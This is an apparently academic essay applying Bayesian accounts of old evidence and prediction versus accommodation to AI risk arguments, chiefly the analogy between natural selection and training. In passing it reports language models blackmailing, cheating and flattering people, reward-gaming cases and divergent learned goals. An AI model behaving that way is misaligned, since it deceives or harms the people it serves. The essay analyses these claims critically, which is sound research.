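Kinney doesn't claim to have proved that every solution of this kind fails. His argument is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the approach to AI, because the tendency claim doesn't entail any of the three bodies of fact. At most, it makes some of them more probable through a broader generalization about optimization or selection.

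The economist in the earlier example has only just connected the Goodhart effect with training objectives. If Kinney is right, she could already judge how likely a rewarded measure is to fail from how often such measures have failed, whether or not she thinks a general law explains the failures. But she has now learned that training objectives may be rewarded measures too, and that can reasonably change her mind about AI. How much it should change her mind depends on how closely training a machine resembles rewarding a school, which discovering an explanation doesn't settle. Human evolution is more like the warehouse fire, because people usually cite it as a single case.

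### Sprenger's combination of the two solutions

Sprenger keeps the idea that the discovery is the evidence, but measures its effect with counterfactual credences, which are those of an imagined scientist who understands the relevant theories but doesn't know the whole observational record and can't see every consequence of a theory. For Sprenger, L can mean that H "accounts for" E in some way weaker than entailment.

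He assumes, first, that E is certain if H and L are both true. He later relaxes this to *nearly* certain, to cover weaker explanations and proofs so long that nobody fully trusts them. He also assumes that if H is false, L makes no difference to the probability of E. His illustration is a man called Steven who has had to cancel a ski trip. Steven mentions that if he had gone, he would have bought a new winter jacket. This shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether he will buy a jacket now. Finally, Sprenger assumes that E is not too probable if H is true but doesn't account for it:

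P(E | H and not-L) < [P(L|H) / P(not-L|H)] × [P(not-L|not-H) / P(L|not-H)]

If L is equally likely whether or not H is true, the right-hand side is 1, and the condition requires only that E be less than certain in this case. From these assumptions Sprenger derives

P(H | E and L) > P(H | E)

Suppose, for illustration, that P(H) is 0.2 and that L has a probability of 0.5 whether or not H is true. E is certain if H and L are both true, and has a probability of 0.3 otherwise. Learning L alone leaves the credence in H at 0.2. Learning E alone raises it to about 0.35, because H might account for E. Learning both raises it to about 0.45. Discovering L therefore adds about 0.1, but only for someone who also knows E.

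This leaves Sprenger open to Pregel's objection that Einstein already knew E when he made his discovery, so a theorem about someone who doesn't know E appears to solve a different problem.

The objection is weaker if the scientist's actual credences are her counterfactual ones after conditionalization on E. In the example, she is then certain of E and has an actual credence of 0.35 in H and about 0.59 in L. When she learns L, her actual credence in H rises to 0.45. Pregel considers this possibility and thinks that the old problem then returns. It does return for a logically omniscient scientist, who was certain of L all along, but the scientist in the example was uncertain of L until she learned it.

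Pregel's other complaint is harder to answer because Sprenger, like Howson, has difficulty saying what the counterfactual credences are. Credences from just before Le Verrier identified the discrepancy would be those of an astronomer in the 1850s, which would not help explain what Einstein thought.

### What the person has learned

In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) asks what entitles Garber to read the new statement as "H entails E". Obeying *modus ponens* isn't enough to guarantee this meaning, because "H and E" obeys the same rule. Anyone who accepts "H and E" must accept E, but nobody thinks that Einstein discovered "H and E". Van Fraassen also imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that a scientist must have learned something whenever old evidence raises her confidence, and who gives this unknown thing a name. Garber's theorems would hold equally well for whatever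 this Bayesian had named.

The obvious remedy is to add the rule that logicians call conditional proof, but this causes problems whichever situations the rule covers. Under the rule, H entails E if E holds in every situation in which H holds. If the rule covers only situations the person still considers possible, E holds in all of them because she knows E. She must then give L a credence of 1 for any H, even one that has nothing to do with E, so she has nothing to discover. If the rule also covers situations where E is false, she must work out what she would believe without E, and all the difficulties of the counterfactual solution return.

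Garber has a partial defence, because he never meant the calculator to define L. The user knows what L means and enters only her credence in it. This may be enough for Einstein, who knew what he had discovered. But the user must still judge how much the discovery should affect her confidence. Van Fraassen concludes that people don't fully grasp what their own theories imply, and that this is a general problem about belief, not specific to scientific evidence.

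Howson objected in 2017 that the approach identifies the wrong evidence. If H and E are written in a formal language, Kurt Gödel's numbering technique turns "H entails E" into a statement about whole numbers. A theory of gravity would then get its support from a truth of arithmetic, which Howson calls bizarre. On Garber's account, physicists since Einstein have also been wrong to say that Mercury's orbit supports general relativity. Howson agrees that the discovery caused the rise in confidence, but he points out that a cause of belief need not be evidence for it, since a drug might also make someone more confident in general relativity.

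He also sees a hidden inconsistency in Hartmann and Fitelson's version. If a person's background knowledge includes the standards for a good explanation, then whether H meets them is a matter of logic. So if X is true, any credence in it below 1 is incoherent. This objection will not persuade anyone who has dropped the assumption of logical omniscience. It also applies less clearly to explanations in biology or economics, where people disagree about the standards.

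On Howson's view, the discovery shows how probable E is given H, and E then confirms H. Judging by the numbers in the example of Sprenger's method, this is closer to its rivals than it sounds. While the scientist is still uncertain of L, E has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.3, or about 2.17. When she then learns L, L has a ratio of about 1.54. Their product is 3.33, the same ratio E would have had if she had known L from the start. She had already given H some credit because it might account for E, and the discovery supplied the rest. If she now counts E again at its full ratio of 3.33, she counts the same support twice.

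Glymour had heard Garber's proposal before publishing his own book, and agreed that the discovered connection is what matters. But he thought this made credences a side issue, and that philosophers should study the connection itself. Sprenger replies that this is a complaint about Bayesian confirmation theory in general, and that the theory has explained much else about scientific reasoning. Glymour's advice is useful for AI risk whether or not he is right about Bayesianism. Before assigning a number to the discovery that selection "explains" something about training, one should say how the two are connected.

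### Beliefs in separate fragments

Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, denies that a person has a single set of credences. He begins with ordinary cases in which people fail to connect things they know or believe. Someone who can't name a country with three u's in its name may agree at once that Uruguay is one. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he once believed a street in Princeton ran east to west, a nearby railway ran north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. Lewis could hold all three beliefs because he used different ones for different purposes.

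Fleisher represents such a person with several *fragments*, each with its own credences and background knowledge for a particular task. When Einstein evaluated general relativity, he used a fragment whose background knowledge left out the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. His credence in the anomaly was below 1 in that fragment, so the anomaly could support the theory in the ordinary way. In the fragment he used for teaching astronomy, he remained certain of it. Fleisher applies the same method to the static problem. A physicist today opens a new fragment to reconsider evidence she learned as a student.

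Without further rules, someone could get any result by choosing a convenient fragment. Fleisher therefore suggests that all of a person's fragments should share one ur-prior, or at least have ur-priors that differ by less than some fixed amount. Each fragment should also contain all the relevant knowledge the person can access except the fact under evaluation.

This account plausibly describes a reader who has known about natural selection and contraception since school but never connected them with AI. It also avoids asking what would have happened if he had never heard of contraception. But he still has to decide what to leave out of the fragment, and Fleisher admits there is no simple procedure for this. If the reader leaves out contraception but keeps everything he knows about small families, he faces the same choice between narrow and broad deletions as before. Fragmentation can explain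 why his confidence rose when he made the connection, but whether it should have risen still depends on how probable the fact is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false.

### What an argument about AI would need

Garber recognised that his theorems didn't settle any historical case. To settle one, we would have to show that the scientist was at first unsure whether H entailed E, that her credences made the entailment count in favour of H, and that discovering it increased her confidence in H. He expected Mercury and the other famous examples to meet these conditions, but called this an intuition.

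An AI argument that relies on this solution also needs a particular person who already had the claim in mind, and a time when she discovered that it explained the fact. A reader who first meets the comparison between selection and training in an essay may qualify, but only on that first reading. A writer who arrived at the tendency claim by thinking about evolution may never have made such a discovery, because he thought of the claim and its connection to the fact at the same time.

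She must also ask how likely she was to find an explanation if the tendency claim were false. Einstein's calculation could easily have given the wrong figure. A comparison between contraception and machine training is harder to get wrong, and a resourceful writer might find one whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the chance of finding a satisfying comparison is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The discovery has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and raises a credence of 0.2 to about 0.22.

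In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose that a known fact supports a hypothesis when people become more confident that the hypothesis is the *only* way to account for it. This test is stricter than asking whether the hypothesis explains the fact. Someone who thinks that training usually instils the intended aims may explain contraception differently, for instance by saying that it is too recent for selection to have responded. A reader convinced by the first explanation has to look just as carefully for rival explanations. The reader in the worked example reached 0.45 by assuming that the competing hypothesis had only an even chance of explaining the fact. If she thinks it 90 percent likely that the competitor explains it too, learning that her own hypothesis does so should leave her at 0.33.

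## Whether it matters that the arguments were built from these facts

Howson's calculation gives the same ratio whether a writer had a hypothesis first and then noticed that it fitted a known fact, or made up the hypothesis to fit the fact. Many people would give less credit in the second case, which philosophers call *accommodation*. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether accommodation is worth less than *prediction*, and Douglas and Magnus still found considerable disagreement when they surveyed the question in *State of the field*. To apply the debate to AI, we first need to know which facts the writers on AI risk used.

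### What the early arguments cite

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the first detailed warnings in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He starts from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, then imagines a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. His other examples are a factory that goes bankrupt because its program maximises the output of bottles, and stories about magic that carries out commands literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice. Wiener describes proxy failure clearly, but the war game and the factory are imaginary, the checkers programs did what their makers wanted, and none of the examples concerns human evolution.

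The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in human extermination. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens instead by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The premise that machines can design better machines doesn't rest on facts about evolution, gamed metrics or early specification gaming.

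Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made human evolution a central example in his essays. His *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) argues that selection for a single criterion produced creatures who want many other things. A chapter he published in 2008 describes a neural network that learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones when its makers wanted it to find tanks. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues mainly from the economic theory of rational choice, but mentions an early program that gamed its own scoring system. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an automated search for an oscillator that produced a radio receiver instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) uses the same circuit and also cites Goodhart's law. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) uses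 human evolution as a leading example of goal divergence.

An argument can cite a fact without depending on it, and Omohundro's would survive without the misbehaving program. Wiener described proxy failure in 1960, and most of the well-known reports of specification gaming came later, so they are closer to predictions of his hypothesis than to facts it was built to fit. The evidence for goal divergence is weaker in this respect, because the writers who made the idea prominent explained it through human evolution, which then seems to be both the source of the idea and the evidence for it.

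### Use-novelty

On the oldest definition, a theory predicts a fact only if nobody had verified the fact when the theory appeared. General relativity would then merely accommodate the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts how Elie Zahar and John Worrall helped replace this definition with *use-novelty*. A fact is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if she knew about it. Zahar thought Mercury's anomaly met this condition, though some historians think Einstein took the anomaly into account while developing the theory.

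Critics objected that the support for a theory shouldn't depend on what its author was thinking. Worrall's later account avoids this by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact, regardless of whether she used it. He divides a theory into a core and free parameters, the details that the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can work it out from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if something else already supports the core. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation.

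The planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's core idea, because the Earth periodically passes other planets as it orbits the Sun. Ptolemy's astronomy could fit the same motion only by adding extra circles and adjusting them. Although people had known about this motion for millennia, it therefore supports Copernicus's core idea unconditionally. Worrall explicitly denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

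Suppose a writer's core claim is that training shapes aims much as natural selection did, and she uses human evolution to settle how far the aims will drift. By Worrall's test, contraception supports her conclusion only if there are independent reasons to accept the core claim. A writer can also argue for goal divergence without using human evolution. If two aims earn the same reward throughout training, the reward does not favor the intended one, as with the robot that learned to head for doorways. Someone who reasoned this way could have expected divergence before she thought about evolution, so human evolution would support her core claim unconditionally. However, this reasoning establishes only the possibility claim. If she relies on the human case for the frequency in the tendency claim, the support is again conditional.

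### Coins and archers

John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was imaginary. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he held that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, while a mere guess gains nothing from being made first.

Patrick Maher's coin example makes it harder to dismiss the view that predicting results counts for more than fitting known ones. One person sees the results of 99 tosses, which follow no obvious pattern, then repeats them and adds that the next toss will land heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method, even if nobody can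 say what it is.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now the first person's forecast for toss 100 seems about as good as the second person's. Anyone can see the pattern, so it no longer matters who spotted it in advance. Lange concluded that accommodation is suspicious when it produces an arbitrary list, whose parts don't support one another.

Roger White compares a theorist whose theory fits the data to an archer who hits a target. The fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories tends to reach the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit. If she did, the design already explains why she chose a theory that fits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White believes that prediction keeps some of this advantage even for someone who knows all the evidence, because nobody can fully check how reliable their own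 standards of evidence are.

This matters for AI because the arguments depend heavily on an author's judgement about which similarities between natural selection and training are important, and readers have to trust that judgement. An author who already knew about contraception can fit her account to it, so the fit is little evidence that her judgement is good.

### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that the danger of accommodation is *overfitting*. Real data contain errors and accidents, so a theory that fits the data too closely probably fits some of those as well. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Annie Accommodator sees all of it before proposing her theory, while Penny Predictor proposes hers after seeing only the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. If we know nothing else about their theories, Penny's success is a reason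 to think she didn't overfit.

If we can examine the theories themselves, we may not need to know this history. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with 2 parameters has a log probability of −50, and a model with 12 parameters has −45. The second fits better, but subtracting k gives scores of −52 and −57, so the first should predict better. Once we have both scores, it makes no difference which scientist saw the data first.

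The writer of an essay about AI can adjust what counts as "divergence", which organisms are relevant, and which features of training resemble selection. Nobody can count all these adjustable choices, so the history of the argument remains useful evidence about whether the writer overfitted it to the facts already known.

A writer may also have many facts to choose from. Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some were likely to show a strong correlation by chance.

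Selection can also weaken the evidence from analogies. Suppose a writer could compare machine training with any of ten processes. Each has a 0.6 probability of showing divergent aims if the tendency claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, independently of the others. If she chooses one process before seeing the result and then finds divergence, the likelihood ratio is 3. If she checks all ten and reports one that diverged, the relevant probability is that at least one diverges, which is almost 1 if the claim is true and about 0.89 if it is false. The ratio is then only about 1.12. Readers who know how the other nine turned out can use all ten results and ignore her selection.

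Building a hypothesis to fit known data does no harm when the data leave little room for choice. Howson imagines drawing tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, and then proposing that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data support this hypothesis very well even though it was built from them. Mayo's example is the average test score of a class. An average calculated from the pupils' scores is certain to fit them, but the calculation would not have produced that figure if it were false. An estimate of how often trained systems acquire the wrong aims would be equally legitimate if it came from a random sample of such systems, but human evolution is not such a sample.

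### A murder case

Mortera and Thompson (2025) show how the order of events can enter a Bayesian calculation in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*. In their example, which closely follows a real case in California, a man is on trial for stabbing a drug dealer in a park. They begin with even odds of guilt. He ran from the scene with the victim's blood on his clothes, a witness saw nobody else nearby, and he refused to answer questions. Together these facts raise the probability that he is the killer to 97 percent.

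He then says the killer was Samoan. Samoans make up about 1 percent of the city's population. A DNA report describes an unknown person's profile from the scene, which would be about 300 times as probable if a Samoan had left it as if someone else had. If the man didn't know about the report when he spoke, the probability of guilt falls to 36 percent. If he did know, it stays above 90 percent.

The difference comes from how likely a guilty man was to tell this story. Mortera and Thompson estimate that a killer who hadn't heard of the report would blame a Samoan 5 percent of the time, while one who knew its contents certainly would. A man who had really seen a Samoan commit the murder would say so in either case. Once the report is in evidence, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 20 in his favour if he hadn't known about it, and 1 if he had. The order has no such effect on the fact that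 he was running, because neither side's story changes how likely that was.

An author who compares training to natural selection is in a similar position to the defendant, though we needn't suspect her of lying. She knew how human evolution had turned out before she chose the comparison, so she might well have made it even if the tendency claim were false.

Mortera and Thompson point out that new evidence can be weaker than old evidence because researchers who already hold a theory may collect or report their results in a way that favours it. The demographers who first recorded falling birth rates, for example, had no theory of AI to favour.

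### Dr. Bad and the cost of copying

In a thought experiment that takes accommodation to its limit, Dr. Bad, an imaginary rival of Einstein, publishes a "theory of gravity" that only lists every observation anyone has made of the planets. The list includes the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so the anomaly has a probability of 1 on his theory, as it does on Einstein's. If only likelihoods matter, the anomaly supports both theories equally. A new measurement would show the difference between them, because Dr. Bad can't know in advance what to add to his list.

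The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defends a solution that doesn't require waiting for new measurements. It uses a *simplicity prior*, which halves a theory's prior probability for every extra bit (binary digit) in its shortest description. Suppose the anomaly takes 20 bits to write down. A theory that gives no information about Mercury can only guess each bit, so it gives the right answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Dr. Bad raises this probability to 1 by copying the answer into his theory, but that makes the theory 20 bits longer and divides its prior by the same factor, so he gains nothing. Einstein's equations produce the answer without containing it, so his theory gets the higher probability without the penalty for extra length.

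This works for theories that someone could write as a computer program, but an informal argument has no agreed code in which to measure its length. "Training is like natural selection" is short, but it leaves readers to work out which similarities matter. A writer who knows about contraception can pick the similarities that lead to the right answer about humans. She has then copied information into her argument, as Dr. Bad did, and counting her words won't reveal it.

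People's track records raise the same problem. If a forecasting website gave points for events that had already happened, a newcomer could claim she would have predicted them all and overtake everyone who had risked being wrong. Nobody can measure a person's description length to check this, so the site has to give points only for forecasts made before the outcome. Someone deciding how far to trust an author on AI has a similar reason to ask what the author predicted in advance.

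### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made, and whether those in economics were important evidence for it. In this theory, an agent chooses between actions by considering how much it wants each outcome and how likely each action is to bring it about. Yudkowsky's fears about advanced AI rest partly on this picture of agents.

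Yudkowsky preferred to cite the Apollo programme, because natural selection had shaped humans for life on the savanna, yet they had gone to the moon. He said that the theory's deep predictions are rarely new, because people have already reached them through common sense. Evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy orgasms, which everyone already knew, but he thought no other theory of the mind specifically implied it. When Ngo repeated his request, Yudkowsky predicted that a trained AI able to solve many novel problems would tend to weigh outcomes and probabilities when allocating resources. Ngo replied that he wanted predictions that had already succeeded.

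They then discussed whether fitting known facts is enough. Ngo said it was easy to make the same kind of claim about things we can and can't verify, and that "any theory can do that". Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if people derive the predictions incorrectly, and that with valid derivations, some theories fit the past much better than others. Ngo agreed that fitting earlier data was important evidence, but said they disagreed about whether the derivations were valid. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and he thought falsifiable predictions were close to the only reliable protection against this.

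Yudkowsky said that for general optimisation processes, "we have only two major datapoints in our dataset, natural selection and humans". In his view, one can either reason carefully about what each theory implies for those two cases, or claim to be modest while relying on unstated theories. Ngo drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if there are only two cases, it is a serious omission that nobody has used the theory to make a successful prediction about either.

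Yudkowsky is right that a known fact can support a theory, and Ngo never denied it. Yudkowsky's method is also sound. He asked how organisms might have looked if evolution had not shaped their desires, and suggested that they could have wanted to roll down hills. This is an informal version of the counterfactual solution, and it gives evolutionary psychology a very high likelihood ratio against a rival theory in which desires are random. Expected utility theory does less well by the same test. Yudkowsky's evidence for it was that people want some things more than others and expect their actions to have effects. Nearly any account of the mind would lead us to expect this, so the ratio is close to 1.

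Hitchcock and Sober's account favours Ngo. A straight line has two adjustable parameters and can pass through any two points, so its perfect fit to two cases is no reason to trust its prediction about a third. Yudkowsky could reply that his theory has almost nothing to adjust, and he did compare its simplicity to that of addition. But a theory that simple doesn't predict which aims an AI will acquire. To conclude that an AI's goals will diverge from the intended ones, he needs further claims about how training forms aims, and those may have many adjustable parts.

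Yudkowsky's prediction wouldn't have settled this either, because an AI that wanted exactly what its makers intended would also weigh outcomes and probabilities. Seeing an AI do this would support expected utility theory, but it wouldn't be evidence for or against the claim that AIs' goals tend to diverge from the intended ones. A useful prediction has to be one on which that claim and its rivals differ.

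Ngo called the lack of successful predictions a warning sign, and accused Yudkowsky of denying that such warning signs exist. Yudkowsky said he already allowed for it by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has a guess about which way is north but shouldn't trust it like a map. So they agreed that the lack of predictions should lower confidence, but disagreed about how much. Earlier that day Yudkowsky had put the chance that an unexpected "miracle" would save humanity below 10 percent, though he attributed much of this to people being unprepared to use one. Two cases that he had known about for years seem a weak basis for that much confidence, unless he had strong independent reasons for the steps from those cases to AI.

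### The charge of explaining only afterwards

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a harsher version of Ngo's complaint. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the argument. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They say that the two men failed to anticipate today's language models or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with this all along. They call it a theory "that only ever explains data after the fact". (They also object that training differs from evolution, which is a separate issue from when the explanation appeared.)

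A fact can still support a theory that was devised later to explain it, as the example of Copernicus shows. The objection that a theory was built from known facts is serious if the theory would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by language models as what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. They also call friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies trained the models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues think this makes the theory immune to evidence.

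It can be consistent to treat a model's bad behaviour as strong evidence for a theory and its good behaviour as weak evidence against it. Suppose that a model behaves badly in a given test with a probability of 0.10 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. Bad behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Good behaviour has a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so it counts only slightly against the theory, but a long series of independent good results would count heavily against it. Defenders of the theory should say in advance how much good behaviour would change their minds, since otherwise they can choose the numbers after seeing the results.

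Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory most naturally predicts that AI systems will plot against people, which we rarely observe. If so, the theory makes a prediction that has mostly failed, which means it is falsifiable. They could consistently mean that the theory fails in its natural form and predicts nothing once its defenders adjust it. They instead attribute the bad behaviour to "human drives", since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. But they too offer this explanation after the fact, and people have done so many things that it is hard to think of any misbehaviour by a language model that it would rule out.

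## Human evolution as a single natural case

Yudkowsky told Ngo that natural selection and humans were the only two major cases of general optimisation anyone had. The argument from human evolution combines them into one case. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, but it produced a species that wants food, sex, status and love, and invented contraception. If training shapes an AI's aims in a similar way, the AI may also have aims that differ from its training criterion.

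### How much the argument claims

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky uses taste as his example. Sugar and fat were scarce 50,000 years ago, so people who liked them were more likely to survive and have children. People still like them now that both are cheap, and a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky points out that someone who set out to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she were starving.

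*Thou Art Godshatter* describes hypothetical agents who care only about inclusive fitness. They would have no interest in sex with birth control. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, not because they liked the taste. Older women would look after their grandchildren until they became so sick that they used more resources than they contributed, and would then kill themselves.

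Some writers have drawn much stronger conclusions than others from the fact that people are not like this. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution in 2019 to illustrate that a search process can produce an agent whose objective differs from the one that guided the search, a modest point close to the possibility claim.

In 2022, Soares took the argument from human evolution further. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and this served their fitness well enough while they couldn't reason about it. Their human descendants could reason about fitness but didn't adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar in AI: abilities will suddenly improve, but the good behaviour of the weaker system will not carry over. He calls this the *sharp left turn*.

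In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the preferences of a mature AI will be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers train it. This is stronger than the tendency claim, which is only that serious failures will be usual. As Barnett and colleagues explain, the book compares predicting an AI's preferences to predicting from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would have huge colourful tails.

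### What natural selection produces

A heritable trait becomes more common if it leads its bearers, or relatives who share it, to have more surviving offspring than others. Natural selection can therefore act only through circumstances that have already occurred. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) conclude that present conditions cannot explain the present design of any organism, because events before its conception determined its genes. If its behaviour still helps it to reproduce, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter.

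The two were among the founders of modern evolutionary psychology, a field that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces to the late 1980s and early 1990s. They criticised colleagues who treated organisms as if they strove to maximise their fitness, because selection can raise fitness over many generations without giving any animal that aim. Yudkowsky's title comes from their statement that organisms execute adaptations. A reed warbler, for example, feeds any chick that gapes in its nest. This usually helps to spread the warbler's genes, but the warbler feeds the chick even when it is a cuckoo.

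Evolution has no goals, and some critics of the AI argument conclude that humans cannot have departed from them. But goal divergence requires only a criterion and an agent whose aims differ from it. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training a neural network, has no goals either. It repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples and slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce that error.

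### Did humans fail by evolution's standard?

"Humans do not pursue genetic fitness" could describe several facts. One is that hardly anybody consciously aims at inclusive fitness. This is undisputed but not very surprising, since biologists had no precise definition of inclusive fitness until 1964. A more telling fact is that people who understand the concept still pass up easy ways to increase their fitness. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and many other men could do the same, but very few try.

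A third fact, that there are now more than eight billion people, seems to point the other way. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, takes this as evidence that evolution succeeded. He counts copies of the genes that make us human, and estimates that our species has done over 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. He compares Soares to an engineer who criticises one component of a machine without noticing how well the machine works. Cannell also says that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out.

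Critics replied in the discussion below Cannell's essay that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a larger total number of genes. Suppose that in a species that reproduces by cloning, carriers of some gene leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by up to 30 percent. Before the gene appears, each animal leaves one surviving offspring on average. The first carriers leave 1.05, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. By then the average is 1.05 × 0.7, or about 0.74, so the population shrinks by about a quarter in each generation and the species may die out.

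Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. His critics thought that most selection happens within a species, and that he had picked an extreme outcome and then called it the target. Cannell does say what would count as failure, but the absence of ruins he points to is weak evidence. We know of only one species that ever built a technological civilisation, so we would expect to find no ruins from others whether or not such species tend to die out.

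The size of the population shows how well human genes have done so far, whereas goal divergence concerns what people want. Both sides could be right, because people can want things other than spreading their genes and still spread them. Population growth therefore bears mainly on the catastrophe claim, and counts somewhat against it. Anyone who replies that human inventions may yet wipe out the species is arguing in a circle if they mean AI.

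Others see fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours some other trait, and deny that it was ever the target. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them. Of these, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 carry one copy, and 16 carry none. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The pale variant rises from 60 to 67.5 percent in the next generation, so it has higher fitness than the dark variant. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, when what he wanted was pale moths.

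The same is true of natural selection, which has no breeder. Soot from English factories gave dark peppered moths the better camouflage, and pale ones regained the advantage when the air became cleaner, so "higher fitness" referred to a different colour each time. On this view, selection favoured people who cared for their children, felt jealous and liked stories, and people still have these traits. Small families needn't be a break with the past either, since some foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. An AI developer who keeps one criterion throughout training might therefore do better than evolution did, because the traits that evolution favoured kept changing.

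Defenders of the AI argument reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother must still go through pregnancy. They also point out that a general drive can lead to entirely new behaviour. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox, which none of their ancestors could have attempted.

Even if people have kept the drives that selection favoured, this doesn't count as a success, because their aims can still differ from the criterion by which selection favoured those drives. The cleaning robot that learned to head for doorways keeps the disposition that training gave it, and it still doesn't clean the house. But the persistence of old drives is awkward for the strongest version of the argument. Nobody could have deduced ice cream from inclusive fitness, yet someone who had watched our ancestors eat honey and fatty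 meat might have made a good guess. An agent's earlier behaviour may be a better guide to its later preferences than the criterion alone.

### Imagining someone who doesn't know what people want

To apply the counterfactual solution, we need to know how likely human motives would have seemed to someone who didn't know them. This is hard to imagine because anyone who tries has human motives herself, and uses them whenever she judges what an evolved creature might be like.

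Yudkowsky and Soares include a dialogue between two aliens watching Earth. Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter offers this fiction in place of research. The dialogue isn't evidence about AI, but an alien observer is a natural, if imperfect, way to imagine someone who doesn't know how humans turned out. If the alien evolved, it can generalise from its own motives, which raises the same difficulty. If somebody built it, its expectations depend on what its makers put in. In either case, a human author who knows how humans turned out decides what the alien finds surprising.

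The biologists whom Tooby and Cosmides criticised are a partial substitute. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that varied social strategies might all express one underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring an animal rears to maturity. A competent biologist could evidently take the theory of selection to predict something close to fitness-seeking, so the human outcome was not obvious in advance. However, Dunbar already knew that people use contraception.

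The choice of what to forget matters here too. Someone who forgets only about humans still knows about warblers and cuckoos, and already expects selection to produce animals that execute adaptations. The human case adds only that an animal able to understand the criterion still doesn't adopt it, which is also the part most relevant to capable AI. So let E be the fact that people who understand inclusive fitness mostly don't make it their aim.

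For the possibility claim, H, the calculation is short. Let G be the statement that selecting or training a system on its results can produce an agent with other aims, in at least some kind of system. If H is true, G is true as well, because AI training is one such process. If G is false, E could not have happened. Assume also that once G is settled, H makes no further difference to E. Then

P(E|H) / P(E|not-H) = 1 / P(G|not-H)

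The ratio depends on how likely it is that some other process can produce divergent aims if AI training cannot. Someone who thinks all such processes are alike might put that probability at 0.1, which gives a ratio of 10. Someone who thinks evolution has defects that AI training lacks might put it at 0.8, which gives 1.25. These numbers are only illustrative, but the disagreement behind them is about how similar evolution and AI training are, not about human behaviour.

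Even a ratio of 10 may not change a person's credence much, because the doorway robot already gives a reason to accept the possibility claim without any biology. A person whose credence was 0.95 on that basis would end at about 0.995.

### The genome bottleneck

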